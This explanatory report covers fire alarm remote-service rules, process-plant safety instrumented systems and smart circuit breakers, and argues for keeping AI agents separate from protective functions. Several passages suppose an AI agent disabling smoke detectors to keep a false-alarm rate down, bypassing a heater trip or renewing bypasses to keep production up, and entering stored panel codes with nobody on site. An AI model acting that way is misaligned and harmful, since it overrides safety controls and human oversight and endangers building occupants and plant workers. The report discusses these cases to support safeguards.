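BS 5839-1:2025 is a code of practice, so a building may depart from most of it by agreement. However, the National Security Inspectorate (NSI), which certifies alarm companies, treats the code's recommendations as mandatory for the firms it approves unless the client has accepted a documented variation, according to NSI's *Revision of BS 5839-1* (2025).

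The 2025 edition has a new clause on remote services. The panel or its gateway should authenticate a connection request before accepting it, and the service provider should first assess how the work might affect the panel. If the work could stop the panel from working properly, the responsible individual must make sure the panel is fully operational afterwards. The edition also recommends that technicians disable as little as practicable during servicing and tell the building's management which areas they have affected. If they cannot repair a fault, they should leave the fault warning visible.

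The British clause refers to EN 50710, a European standard that covers remote services for fire and security systems and for the management systems connected to them. The introduction to this standard, CENELEC's *Requirements for the provision of secure remote services for fire safety systems* (2021), explains that strict procedures help to avoid "unintended deactivating parts" of the system. Much earlier British industry guidance, FIA's *Guidance policy on the remote access and control of fire detection* (2008), also aimed to stop remote users from accidentally downgrading an alarm system, and gave examples of functions they must not use.

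EN 50710 allows for remote users that are automated systems as well as people. According to the extracts that FIA reproduces, each authorisation must identify the "authorised person / automation system" doing the work, and must be at least as strict as the authorisation for direct access on site. The server must record logins and operations with their times. The contract between the client and the service provider must specify the permitted operations, how the client authorises each one, and how the provider handles automated sessions. It must also limit the length of active sessions, which would close the gap that the American inactivity timer leaves for an agent.

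Under the FIA's 2026 guidance, someone must check the site in person before anyone silences or resets an alarm remotely. Anyone disabling a device remotely must first consult the responsible person, and the panel must show that the device is disabled. In England and Wales, the responsible person is usually the employer or whoever controls the premises, and courts can convict them for failing in their fire safety duties. The guidance also recommends telling the client and the alarm receiving centre when remote work starts and ends, and having a competent person check the system on site afterwards.

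The FIA requires a visit before silencing an alarm but only a conversation before disabling detectors, even though disablement can leave an area without detection for days. The reason is probably timing. A sounding alarm may mean that there is a fire now, and only someone in the building can find out. A planned disablement leaves time to talk, though the conversation has to cover the extra risk while the detectors are off.

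German practice puts more weight on having staff on site. *Sichere Ferndienste für Zugriffe auf automatische Löschanlagen (Remote Services)* (2024), from the fire protection trade association bvfa, prohibits remote operations during an alarm and requires the operator to stop if an alarm starts. Staff on site must first release the panel for remote operation. According to bvfa, a remote service may include only actions that staff on site could have taken themselves or whose results they can check, and glancing at a panel that shows no fault does not count as a check.

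Manufacturers give more practical reasons for having someone on site. Litterst (2023), head of standards at the fire alarm maker Hekatron, explains in *Fernüberwachung von BMA* that the alarm system is briefly out of operation while it receives changes. A person on site can also step in if something goes wrong. Schrack Seconet's *EN 50710* gives suppressing alarms and setting off external sirens as examples.

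bvfa does not count local operation over a building's own network as a remote service if that network has no connection to the public one. The German guidance might therefore not cover an agent on an isolated server in the basement, although the American definition seems to include it. The danger to the people upstairs is the same whether or not the network is isolated, so the owner would do well to apply the remote rules anyway.

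Fire alarm companies also face commercial pressure to send fewer people to site. BHE and bvfa both mention staff shortages as a reason for remote tools, and Litterst reports that remote access had already saved Hekatron's customers more than 5,000 trips. Many of those trips were presumably only to read a panel or diagnose a fault, which works well remotely. The savings are a weaker argument for silencing an alarm without first having someone check the building.

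### Dust on the fourth floor

Suppose a contractor will be sanding plaster on the fourth floor of an eight-storey office from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m., while people work on the other floors. Each floor has 30 smoke detectors. An AI agent that schedules building work and runs the ventilation predicts that the dust will probably set off a detector and empty the building, so it seeks to disable the fourth-floor zone for the day.

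Reducing false alarms is a sensible aim. BS 5839-1:2025 recommends a preliminary investigation when a building has more than four false alarms per 100 detectors in a year, and an in-depth investigation when it has more than five. This office would pass the first threshold at its tenth false alarm of the year and the second at its thirteenth. But if the owner told the agent to keep that rate down, the agent could easily do so by disabling detectors, because a disabled detector causes no false alarms.

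The table gives the main requirements for a person who wanted to disable the zone from outside the building.

| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act | A qualified person on site, who may also enable remote maintenance | The service provider, within its contract and after consulting the responsible person | A trained remote operator, once staff on site have released the panel |
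| When someone must be on site | During any remote action that changes the system | Afterwards, to check the system | During the work, and afterwards for a function test |
| Whom to tell | The fire department and fire code official at once; the owner within eight hours | The responsible person; the alarm receiving centre at the start and end | The client, the staffed alarm post and sometimes public authorities |
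| What to record | Remote access, in a log that the owner reviews yearly | Logins, operations and times, in an audit trail open to the client | All remote actions, for an agreed period |

An agent could handle nearly all the notices and records, probably better than a busy site manager. It can message the fire department, the owner and the receiving centre at eight o'clock and again when the zone is back on. Prompt notice would also avoid a dispute over the American eight-hour rule. *Fireside Chat* reads the rule as applying only to outages longer than eight hours, which would exempt this job, but the wording can equally mean that the owner must be told within eight hours of any impairment.

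The agent could also disable less of the system, and for less time, than a technician in a hurry, who might well switch off the whole floor until Friday. On many panels, disabling a zone also switches off its manual call points, so a plasterer who saw flames and pressed one would not set off the alarm. The agent might propose disabling only the eight detectors nearest the sanding, leaving the call points on, and restoring the detectors if the work finishes early.

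Disabling the detectors is a bigger problem, because the American draft does not clearly permit an agent or a human technician to do it remotely. The draft permits remote changes for testing and maintenance, and lists silencing, resetting and operating emergency control functions. It does not mention disabling detectors, and sanding a wall is not maintenance of the fire alarm. The safest reading is that a qualified person should disable the detectors at the panel.

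That person can also see things that the agent's records leave out. The work permit may mention sanding but not the angle grinder the contractor brought to cut a steel bracket. Sheets of plasterboard may be blocking the stairs, or someone may be working in a closed office at the far end. The building work can make a fire more likely and harder to escape while the detectors are switched off. An agent with cameras would notice some of this, but it could not see behind a closed door.

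A password, like a tap in a phone app, is poor evidence that anyone has checked in person. If a technician stores the panel's code in the agent's settings to save time, the agent can enter it with no qualified person on site. A key switch on the panel, which someone has to turn by hand, would enforce the rule much better. The owner could also give the agent its own account with read-only access. EN 50710's rule on identifying automation systems would make that account's actions easy to trace.

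The fire watch needs people as well. An agent could monitor a thermal security camera during the sanding, but it would not be part of the fire alarm system. The 2025 edition of NFPA 72 recognises a type of fire detector that uses thermal imaging, but that detector is part of the alarm system and has its own requirements. The agent also could not put out a smouldering dust sheet or help someone down the stairs. A camera would still be a good addition to the patrol, because it might spot a hot patch that the patroller had just walked past.

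At four o'clock the agent could send the panel a command to restore the detectors. The most likely mistake is a false alarm from dust still in the air, but the command does not guarantee that the floor is protected again. Contractors often put plastic caps over detectors to keep dust out, and a detector with its cap still on may look normal at the panel even though smoke can't reach it. Somebody has to walk the floor, check that the caps are off and test the detectors.

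Under the codes, someone is also expected to answer for the decision. NFPA 72 requires installers to show a licence or certificate, and English law holds the responsible person to account for the building's fire precautions. An agent has no licence to lose and cannot appear in court. If it disabled the zone on its own and a fire broke out, investigators would turn to the owner, who might not have known the detectors were off.

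Requiring a person to be present can become a formality. A night guard may release the panel without leaving the desk, and an agent that asked for a photograph of the work area might get a better check than the guard would make alone. For the fourth floor, the agent could prepare the request, name the eight detectors and ask the technician to confirm that there is no hot work and the stairs are clear. The technician would then turn the key, and the agent would keep reminding the site manager until someone had removed the caps and tested the detectors.

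## Safety shutdown systems in process plants

The most important protection in a refinery or chemical plant shuts equipment down automatically. A fire alarm system mostly warns people so they can act, but in a plant there may be no time for that. Engineers also quantify how often this protection may fail, which lets them estimate how much safety a plant loses if its controller can disable the protection.

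### A fired heater and its trip

Refineries heat many liquids by pumping them through metal tubes inside a gas-fired heater. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, explains in a January 2025 podcast that if the liquid stops flowing, nothing carries the heat away, and the tubes can overheat and burst. If the tubes hold water, a burst damages some equipment. But in some refinery units they hold hydrogen, hydrocarbons and toxic hydrogen sulphide at more than 1,000 pounds per square inch, and a burst could kill people.

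The trip that protects against this has three parts. A sensor measures the flow through the tubes. A logic solver, usually a specialised computer, compares the reading with a fixed limit. If the flow is too low, a final element, in this case a valve, brings the heater to a safe state by cutting off the fuel gas. Engineers call the whole chain a safety instrumented system. If any one part fails, the trip fails, unless the designer has duplicated that part.

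A trip is expensive because operators have to purge the firebox of gas before relighting the heater, and they may also have to restart a reactor or distillation column that depends on it. To avoid this, some companies delay the trip, since tubes can often survive for many minutes without flow. They program the ordinary control system to first turn the burners down to a minimum flame while someone gets the spare pump running.

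Suppose an AI agent runs the heater through that control system, with instructions to keep production up. Turning the burners down early is a good way to avoid a trip. Bypassing the trip is very dangerous, but it would also keep the heater running, and on most days the production figures would be just as good.

### Safety integrity levels

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) govern most of these systems. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* (Derbyshire, 2016) describes IEC 61508 as the general standard for electronic safety systems and IEC 61511 as the version for process plants. Other industries, including carmaking, have their own versions. The requirements of IEC 61511 are in its first part, which has had two editions with different clause numbers. India adopted the 2003 edition unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009).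 The 2016 edition is the IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), which the IEC amended in 2017.

Both standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. For a function that acts only when something goes wrong, such as the heater's trip, the level depends on the probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the device does not work when the plant needs it. The first edition of IEC 61511 sets these bands:

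| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in accidents |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A device on the boundary between two bands gets the lower level, so one that fails on exactly 1% of demands is SIL 1. Process plants rarely use SIL 4, and the first edition tells designers to avoid it where they reasonably can, for example by making the process itself less dangerous.

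The percentages work best for parts that wear out. A maker can test many valves and estimate how often they stick. Mistakes in a specification or program, however, cause the same failure every time the same conditions arise. The Bureau of Indian Standards text calls these systematic failures and says nobody can quantify them statistically. The standards deal with them mainly by prescribing how engineers design, review and test the system. A SIL therefore covers the development process as well as a failure rate, and a good test score alone would not be enough to get one.

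### Separating control from protection

Under IEC 61508, a plant's designers can either keep the control system separate from the safety systems and independent of them, or treat it as a safety system too and build it to the same standard. Most plants keep them separate. A control system is large and engineers change it often, so building all of it to a safety standard would be slow and expensive.

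IEC 61511 takes the same approach. Under clause 11.2.4 of the first edition, a control system that does not meet the standard must be separate enough that it cannot compromise the shutdown system. For shutdown systems that also run ordinary functions, a note to clause 11.2.2 explains that independence means neither a failure of the ordinary functions nor programming access to them can cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. The condition on programming access matters for AI agents because an agent with no faults may still be able to change something it shouldn't.

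The two systems may share some equipment, but if a part's failure would both upset the process and weaken the protection, clause 11.2.10 allows designers to share that part only after an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. For example, a single flow sensor might serve both the heater's controller and its trip. If it stuck at a normal reading, the controller would keep heating an empty tube and the trip would not react.

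Information can flow out of the shutdown system fairly freely, so an agent may read whether the trip is working. Write access is much more restricted. Clause 11.6.4 requires smart sensors to be write-protected against accidental remote changes unless a safety review allows write access. Attackers have already reached the safety controller of a working plant, so a connection that lets an agent write to the trip could give an intruder a way in. Derbyshire reports that the second edition made a security risk assessment mandatory in clause 8.2.4.

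Control functions such as the heater's minimum flame prevent accidents, and IEC 61511 lets designers count them as protection up to a limit. Clause 9.4.2 of the first edition allows credit for reducing accidents by a factor of less than 10. Clause 9.3.2 of the second allows a factor of 10, which Derbyshire notes was already common practice. Anyone who wants to claim more has to build the control system to the safety standard.

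The second edition also limits how often designers can count the same control system as protection. Under clause 9.3.4, they may count one protective function that runs through the control system if a control failure starts the dangerous sequence, and two if something else starts it, such as a broken pump. Kenexis applies this to the heater. If the flow controller fails, designers may count either the operator's response to a high-temperature alarm on the control screens or the automatic minimum flame, but not both. In practice, the minimum flame probably wouldn't count, because it usually relies on the same flow sensor as the failed controller.

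Marszal says he has recommended the two-item limit since the 1990s. His calculations show that two functions sharing only the control system's processor can together reduce accidents by a factor of 100, but that three cannot reach 1,000 because they share that processor. If one AI agent set the flow, interpreted the alarm and decided when to turn down the burners, the three functions would share much more than a processor. One misjudgement could defeat all three, so it is hard to see how designers could count them separately.

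Adding a second agent may not help much. Under a note to clause 9.3.5 of the second edition, a backup controller waiting to take over is not independent of the main one, because the two share parts and hidden faults. A second copy of an AI model that checks the first has the same problem, since both copies are likely to misread the same unusual situation.

### The cost of a shared fault

A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why engineers care so much about independence. Suppose the controller causes 0.1 demands a year on the safety device, or one every ten years, and the device fails on 1% of them. If the two failures are independent, the plant has 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year, or one every thousand years.

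Now suppose that the fault that causes the demand sometimes disables the device too, and call the probability of this *q*. When it happens, an accident is certain. Otherwise the device still fails on 1% of demands. The accident rate becomes:

0.1 × [*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.01]

| *q* | Accidents a year | Compared with full independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | the same |
| 0.001 | 0.0011 | 1.1 times as many |
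| 0.01 | 0.0020 | twice as many |
| 0.1 | 0.0109 | about 11 times as many |
| 0.5 | 0.0505 | about 50 times as many |

At *q* = 0.1, the plant can expect an accident about every 92 years instead of every thousand. The device now fails on 10.9% of demands, too often even for SIL 1, and reduces accidents by a factor of only about nine. The company has paid for a dedicated shutdown system but gets less protection than it could claim for an ordinary control function under the standard.

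A more reliable device would barely reduce the accident rate. If it failed on only 0.1% of demands, the rate at *q* = 0.1 would drop from 0.0109 to 0.0101. Most of the remaining accidents would come from the shared fault, which a more reliable device cannot prevent.

If an AI agent controlled the plant better and caused a demand only once every hundred years, the accident rate at *q* = 0.1 would be 0.00109 a year, almost the same as for the original controller with full independence. This is a reasonable argument for trusting a very good agent with the trip, but the rate would be only 0.0001 if the same agent could not disable it. Giving the agent that power would lose nearly all of the safety gained from its better control.

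The plant also couldn't claim such a low demand rate in its safety calculations. Clause 8.2.2 of the first edition does not allow designers to assume that a control system that doesn't conform to the standard has fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 a year, which is close to the figure in the example. An excellent agent would still make the plant safer, but the designers would have to design the protection as if the agent were an ordinary control system.

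Independence doesn't protect a plant from a controller that causes more demands. An agent that learns to run the heater close to its limits might cause one demand a year instead of one every ten years, and accidents would become ten times as common even if *q* were zero. The first edition requires plants to compare the actual demand rate with the one they assumed. It also advises them to review how changes to the control system affect demands, and putting an agent in charge would be one such change.

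### What *q* means for an AI agent

For an AI agent, *q* is the chance that the mistake endangering the plant also leads the agent to disable the protection. Suppose the heater's control sensor sticks at a normal reading while the real flow falls. The trip has its own sensor, which shows the flow dropping towards the limit. If the agent trusts the control sensor, it will keep the burners high and treat the trip's sensor as faulty. An agent with permission to bypass faulty sensors would then bypass the trip to prevent what looks like a false shutdown.

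The agent's second action follows sensibly from its first mistake, so *q* could be high. The second edition calls failures dependent when the chance of both happening is greater than the product of their separate chances. Two valve failures may be dependent because the same dirt makes both valves stick. In this example, the failures are dependent because the agent's reasoning leads from the first to the second.

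Other mistakes would not have this effect. An agent that sent the wrong setting to a pump because of a formatting error would have no particular reason to touch the trip. So *q* is an average over all the mistakes that could cause a demand, and it depends on which ones are common.

Human operators also have a *q*, since a person who trusts the wrong sensor may also use the bypass switch. A fair comparison of agents and operators needs both figures. HSE's working figure of one failure in ten measures how often operators fail to respond correctly when action is needed, so it can't be used as the human *q*.

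Measuring *q* directly would take impractically long. To be 95% confident that *q* is below 0.01, a company would need to see about 300 demands in a row in which the agent left the protection alone. At 0.1 demands a year, that is 3,000 years of operation, or 30 years at 100 identical plants. The company would surely replace the AI model many times in those years, and each new version might make different mistakes.

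The second edition already addresses a similar problem with ordinary parts. When a plant chooses a device for its good record, clause 11.5.3.3 requires the plant to identify the device's exact revision and to justify the record again after any change. A new model, rewritten instructions or an extra tool could each count as a change to an agent.

Simulators can produce demands much faster and are the obvious way to look for bad cases. But they include only the faults their designers thought of, and *q* depends heavily on unusual faults. A simulator can therefore show that *q* is too high, but it is much weaker evidence that *q* is low.

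Separation avoids most of this difficulty. Both editions allow engineers to assess common-cause failures qualitatively. If they can show that the agent cannot write to the trip, change its sensor or use its bypass tools, they don't have to estimate how often it would misuse them. They still have to consider physical causes, such as dirt that blocks both flow sensors, but engineers have studied those for decades.

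### Who may bypass a trip, and for how long

Plants need to bypass trips, usually to repair or test a part without stopping production. The second edition defines a bypass as anything that prevents all or part of the shutdown system from doing its job. Its examples include blocking a sensor's signal, holding a valve in its normal position and using an engineering tool to force an input to a chosen value. An agent with access to the engineering tool could therefore bypass a trip.

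The table compares the main rules in the two editions. For the second edition, it uses the clauses that Derbyshire and the trade website Instrumentation Tools quote.

| | First edition (2003) | Second edition (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | A key lock or password on bypass switches (11.7.1.3) | Authorisation for every bypass (16.2.7) |
| Time limit | No separate limit for bypasses | A defined maximum time (11.8.4), which operators must know (16.2.3) |
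| Indication | An alarm, a procedure or both to alert the operator (11.8.3) | An indication and a log entry for every bypass (16.2.7) |
| Compensating measures | Extra precautions in the written procedures (16.2.2) | Measures that keep the plant safe (11.8.5), which a hazard analysis has found adequate (16.2.4) |
| What must keep working | Alarms and manual shutdown (11.7.2.2) | The same (11.7.3.2) |

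The time limit matters because a bypassed device fails on every demand. In the illustrative plant, a trip that normally fails on 1% of demands would fail on about 2% if it spent 88 hours a year in bypass with nothing in its place. If someone accidentally left a bypass in place for a month, the trip would fail on about 9% of demands that year.

Long bypasses are a practical problem. Derbyshire notes that safety calculations often assume a repair time of eight hours, which can be far too optimistic, for instance when the plant has no spare part. The second edition now requires plants to identify the spares they need and keep them available. An agent could do well at checking that the part is in the storeroom before a technician starts, keeping the log and warning the shift supervisor when the time is nearly up.

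The agent should not control the time limit on a bypass. An agent that can renew a bypass each time it expires can keep it in place indefinitely, just as it could keep a CO alarm quiet by repeatedly pressing the silence button. The shutdown system could count the renewals and refuse another until a person turns a key.

While the heater's trip is out of service, the plant might compensate by posting a worker beside the manual fuel valve with a radio and a separate flow gauge. For repairs to a part with no backup, clause 11.3.2 of the first edition requires such temporary measures to reduce risk at least as much as the working system did. An agent could watch the gauge too, and boredom would not distract it. But if the trip reduced accidents by a factor of 100, an agent in the ordinary control system could reduce them by at most a factor of 10. It would also be a poor substitute if it were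 running the heater, because the trip is partly there to protect against the agent's own mistakes.

Some bypasses are a normal part of starting up. For example, a heater may have a safety trip that shuts it down when a sensor downstream of the fuel valve detects low gas pressure. The sensor reads almost no pressure until the valve opens, so operators need a temporary override to light the burners. Instrumentation Tools recommends building start-up overrides into the shutdown system's logic, with conditions on when they apply, because this leaves a better record than forcing signals by hand.

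These overrides are the best industrial precedent for letting an agent act within fixed limits. The agent could ask to start the heater, and the shutdown system would apply the override only if the conditions held, then remove it after a set time. Clause 11.7.1.5 of the first edition similarly allows the control system to write to particular variables in the shutdown system, provided that the plant confirms that the right value has arrived and does not weaken the protection.

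According to a note to the same clause, a control system that can select bypasses becomes safety-related if its failure could then stop the shutdown system from working on demand. An AI agent that can itself decide when to bypass the trip would need the same kind of safety evidence as the trip. If the agent can only send a request that the shutdown system checks and may refuse, the evidence can focus on the checking logic, which is much simpler.

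### What the standards allow AI to do

Engineers have no settled method yet for producing that evidence for an AI agent. IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard, rates techniques for each SIL. One of these techniques is using artificial intelligence to correct faults. Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021), in *AI at work*, report that the standard neither recommends nor discourages it at SIL 1. The 2010 edition marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4, and a developer who uses it anyway is expected to justify the choice.

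This entry covers only software that uses AI to correct its own faults, not an agent that decides when to bypass a trip. The committee wrote it long before language models could operate equipment. Becker and colleagues also point out that another part of IEC 61508 describes AI as a very efficient way to predict and correct faults, so the committee saw some value in the technique.

The first edition of IEC 61511 restricts artificial intelligence more directly, but only in programmable logic solvers that plants may use without full certification under IEC 61508 because they have worked well before. For SIL 2, clause 11.5.5.6 requires a formal assessment to show, among other things, that the system does not use artificial intelligence. The clause also bans dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself while running. Both features make past performance a weaker guide to future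 behaviour.

Some researchers argue that the SIL method does not suit AI. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes replacing fixed lists of measures with an assurance case, a structured argument that the measures chosen for a particular system are sufficient. Whoever makes the argument has to convince an assessor for each system, which takes more judgement than checking a list.

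The limited accuracy of AI models is a weaker objection to using them in safety shutdown systems than it may seem. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, notes that AI models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy, far short of the hourly failure rates that railway standards demand, and gives this as a reason why railways do not use AI for functions that must meet those rates. But accuracy measures errors per decision, while the railway standards limit dangerous failures per hour. For a trip that acts only on demand, 99% accuracy would fall at the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, if it held in real emergencies. This is hard to demonstrate because emergencies are rare and often unlike the data used to test the model.

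ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (2024), known as TR 5469, describes risks and methods for three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and in the design of safety functions. The heater with its separate trip belongs to the second group. As a technical report, TR 5469 gives information but sets no requirements. Ladkin (2024), commenting on the report in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, considers it an open question how to verify machine-learning components for safety-critical use.

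A follow-up, TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. Its first part covers the same three uses and is meant to be applied alongside existing safety standards, according to the project description, *Artificial intelligence*, from DIN, the German standards body. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, contains examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A plant designer can use these documents to organise a safety argument but still needs to keep the agent separate from the trip.

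### The December 2025 guidance

CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, and their partners give the most direct official advice on language models in plants. They say such models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. An invented flow reading would be especially dangerous to an operator deciding whether a trip was false.

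The agencies accept some uses of AI in plants. They describe small predictive models that run close to the equipment and detect unusual readings. They expect language models to work mostly in business systems, on data exported from the plant. They prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI, and the AI has no permanent connection back into the plant. An agent that controlled the heater directly would go well beyond this arrangement.

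Where AI does control equipment, the guidance recommends limiting what it may do without a person involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also calls for logging the AI's actions under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines, much as EN 50710 does for remote work on fire alarms. The log would be less useful if the agent acted through an engineer's account.

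The agencies acknowledge that human approval has limits. Operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need to run the plant without it, and may miss a danger that the AI missed. A person who approves every bypass the agent proposes adds little protection. Plants can reduce these risks by training operators to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or the sound and vibration of the equipment.

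The guidance is voluntary and includes no failure rates or tests to support its conclusion about language models. It also dates from 2025, and models have become much more capable since then. Greater capability may well reduce the number of demands an agent causes, but it does not show that *q* is low.

The agencies also want plants to plan for bypassing the AI itself and returning to conventional automation or manual control if its output falls outside safe limits. For the heater, an operator should be able to disconnect the agent and let the old flow controller take over while the trip stays in service.

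## Circuit breakers, and equipment whose protection is deliberately omitted

A refinery needs key switches, write protection and written procedures to stop its controller from interfering with a safety trip. A household circuit breaker gets much of the same independence from a spring, a latch and a strip of metal. But manufacturers now also sell breakers that people can control through an app, so an AI agent that manages a home's electricity may be able to open them remotely, and often close them too.

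### How a breaker trips

A latch inside the breaker holds its contacts together against a spring that would otherwise pull them apart. Different faults release the latch in different ways.

An overload is a current somewhat higher than the wires can safely carry, for instance when two heaters share a circuit. The current warms a strip of two bonded metals, which bends and eventually releases the latch. Because the strip takes time to bend, a motor can briefly draw extra current while it starts. A short circuit, in which a live wire touches another conductor, produces a far larger current, and a magnet releases the latch almost at once. *Trip-Free/Nontrip-Free Circuit Breakers*, a US Navy training text, describes the magnet tripping a breaker before the strip has time to react.

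Two other faults can involve too little current to move either part. Current that leaks to earth through someone's body can kill at well under an ampere. Ground-fault protection compares the current flowing out with the current coming back and trips when they differ. Eaton's *AbleEdge Smart Breaker FAQ* gives the threshold as 5 milliamperes. Arcing, in which current jumps a gap, for example in a damaged cord, can start a fire at ordinary currents. Arc-fault breakers use electronics to detect the irregular current that an arc produces.

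The strip and the magnet run on the fault current and have no software or connection through which anyone could send them a command. Ground-fault and arc-fault protection depend on electronics, which a maker could in principle alter with an update. Eaton's smart breaker has ground-fault but not arc-fault protection. It receives updates over Wi-Fi and keeps protecting the circuit if the internet connection fails. The FAQ doesn't say whether an update can change the ground-fault threshold.

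### Holding the handle on

Someone tired of resetting a breaker might tape its handle in the "on" position. A trip-free breaker will still trip, because the link between the handle and the contacts gives way when the latch releases, letting the contacts open while the handle stays in place. On a nontrip-free breaker, the tape would keep the current flowing.

UL 489, the US product standard for breakers, requires the trip-free design, according to Schneider Electric's *Will a circuit breaker still trip if it is locked*. Section 240.80 of the National Electrical Code (NEC), NFPA's model code for wiring, also requires it (quoted in EC&M's *Circuit Breaker Method of Operation*, 2014). IEC 60898-1, the international standard for household breakers, does too.

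Software could try to do what the tape does by sending a continuous "close" command. Electrical Industry's *The Importance of Trip-Free Operation and Its Characteristics* explains that the contacts of a trip-free breaker must open and stay open even if the closing signal continues. In a mechanically trip-free breaker, a mechanical release can open the contacts whatever the closing device is doing. An agent stuck in a loop of "close" commands therefore could not prevent the trip either.

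This protection needs no password and works the same way whoever operates the handle. But it only guarantees that the breaker can open, and doesn't stop anyone from closing it again soon afterwards.

### Smart breakers on sale

*Intelligent Molded Case Circuit Breakers* (Vakili, 2020) reproduces the NEC definition, under which a breaker opens automatically on too much current but closes only by "nonautomatic means". Closing doesn't always have to be done by hand, because Section 240.80 accepts electrical or pneumatic operation as long as people can also operate the breaker manually. Manufacturers therefore have some freedom over remote closing.

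Owners of Leviton's first-generation smart breakers could trip them remotely but had to turn them back on by hand (Leviton, 2020). The second generation, released in August 2023, lets owners switch circuits both off and on remotely. Leviton probably made the change for energy management, since a breaker that software can open but not close is not much use for charging a car every night when electricity is cheap.

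Eaton's app can close a breaker remotely, but it can't reset one that has tripped. The app opens and closes a second set of contacts, separate from the main contacts, which the handle and trip mechanism control. Simms, Lockhart and Erb (2001) describe such an arrangement in a patent that Eaton now owns, with the two sets in series, so that current flows only when both are closed. After an overload or short circuit, the main contacts stay open until someone moves the handle to "off" and back to "on", so no command to the second set can restore power.

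| Breaker | Can software open it? | Can software close it again? | Can software clear a fault trip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leviton, first generation | Yes | No | No |
| Leviton, second generation | Yes | Yes | Leviton's help page doesn't say |
| Eaton AbleEdge | Yes | Yes, if software opened it | No, after an overload or short circuit |

The FAQ is less clear about ground faults. It rules out remote closing after an overload or short circuit, but its general advice is to reset any tripped breaker by hand. Anyone connecting an agent through Eaton's open programming interface should find out whether a breaker can be closed remotely after a ground fault.

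Software has more control over some industrial breakers. Their management programs offer authorised users an "on" command even when the breaker's status is "tripped", although a lockout on the breaker itself may still block the command.

### Restoring power to a fault, or to a person

A tripped breaker cuts off a fault but doesn't repair it. Schneider Electric warns that closing a breaker without first inspecting the equipment it feeds can cause death or serious injury. Its procedure for an industrial model has staff identify the cause, clear the fault and check the load before resetting the breaker. After a short circuit, they also inspect the breaker and the switchboard before the reset.

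If someone closes a breaker onto a short circuit, it should trip again, but before it does, the fault can burn insulation or throw out molten metal. Each interruption also wears the breaker. Programmers often have software retry failed requests, which is harmless when loading a web page. An agent might well treat a breaker the same way and repeatedly send current into a damaged cable.

The agent would also have little evidence about the state of the circuit. Once the breaker has opened, the meter reads zero whether the cable is intact or charred. Readings from just before the trip may suggest a cause, but they can't show whether it is still there. An electrician can unplug the appliances, test the insulation and check for a burning smell.

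The other danger is to anyone touching the wires. ABB's *Off-Grid Manager Overview* describes a home system that switches off circuits during a power cut to save capacity. After at least five minutes, it restores a "flexible" circuit once there is enough power to cover that circuit's predicted peak. Suppose a resident finds a dead socket during the outage and takes off its cover. If the sun comes out and the battery charges, the system could turn the circuit back on while the resident is holding the wires. Ground-fault protection might limit the shock, but not if the resident touched both conductors.

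Looking at the panel might not help the resident either, because an Eaton smart breaker's handle stays in the "on" position when software opens the breaker. The resident can instead switch the handle off, lock it there and test the wires before touching them. Because the breaker has two sets of contacts in series, the agent then can't restore the power, even if it is wrong about who is at home.

### Changing the limit

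Most home breakers have a fixed overload limit, but many larger ones are adjustable. The NEC normally requires designers to treat an adjustable breaker as if it were set to its maximum, so that the wires are thick enough for any setting chosen later. Section 240.6(D) lets them use the actual, lower setting of a remotely adjustable breaker if the owner restricts local access and secures the remote connection, as Electrical Contractor's *Cybersecurity in the NEC* (2025) explains in a passage sponsored by Eaton.

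The safety of the wires then depends on who can change the breaker's trip setting. If an agent with valid credentials raised it from 400 to 800 amperes, wires sized for 400 could overheat without tripping the breaker. As with a changed alarm threshold, nothing would look wrong, so being able to change the setting is probably more dangerous than being able to close the breaker remotely.

Software can also prevent overloads. A power control system limits the total current, so a household can add a car charger without paying for a larger supply. According to Hofkin's *Article 130 Energy Management Systems*, the 2026 NEC requires such a system to have its own certification, go to a predefined state if it fails, and let only qualified technicians change its overload settings. NFPA's *Working Draft of Panel Meeting Output* (2024) shows the committee replacing the warning label's statement that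 the setting "shall not be bypassed" with one that only a qualified person may change it.

Eaton has a similar rule for its Load Interlock, which keeps two large appliances from running at once. Only a qualified person may set up, modify or delete the interlock. An agent could still schedule the dryer and the car charger around it. If the interlock failed, the ordinary breakers could still trip.

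### Fire pumps

Opening a breaker may not always be safe. Eaton says its smart breaker comes only in a size for large appliances because smaller circuits often feed lighting, refrigerators or medical equipment, which usually need to stay on.

The NEC doesn't require overload protection for wires where losing power would create a hazard, though it still requires protection against short circuits. EC&M's *Protecting Conductors Part 1* gives the example of a crane that lifts scrap cars with an electromagnet, which would drop the car if an overload trip cut the power.

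Its other example is the fire pump, which supplies a building's sprinklers and hoses. Equipment is usually shut down before its wires overheat, but EC&M's *Article 695 and Fire Pumps* (2016) explains that this motor has to keep running no matter what. An overloaded motor may burn out, but it delivers water until then. Disconnecting a short-circuited motor loses little, because it has already stopped delivering water.

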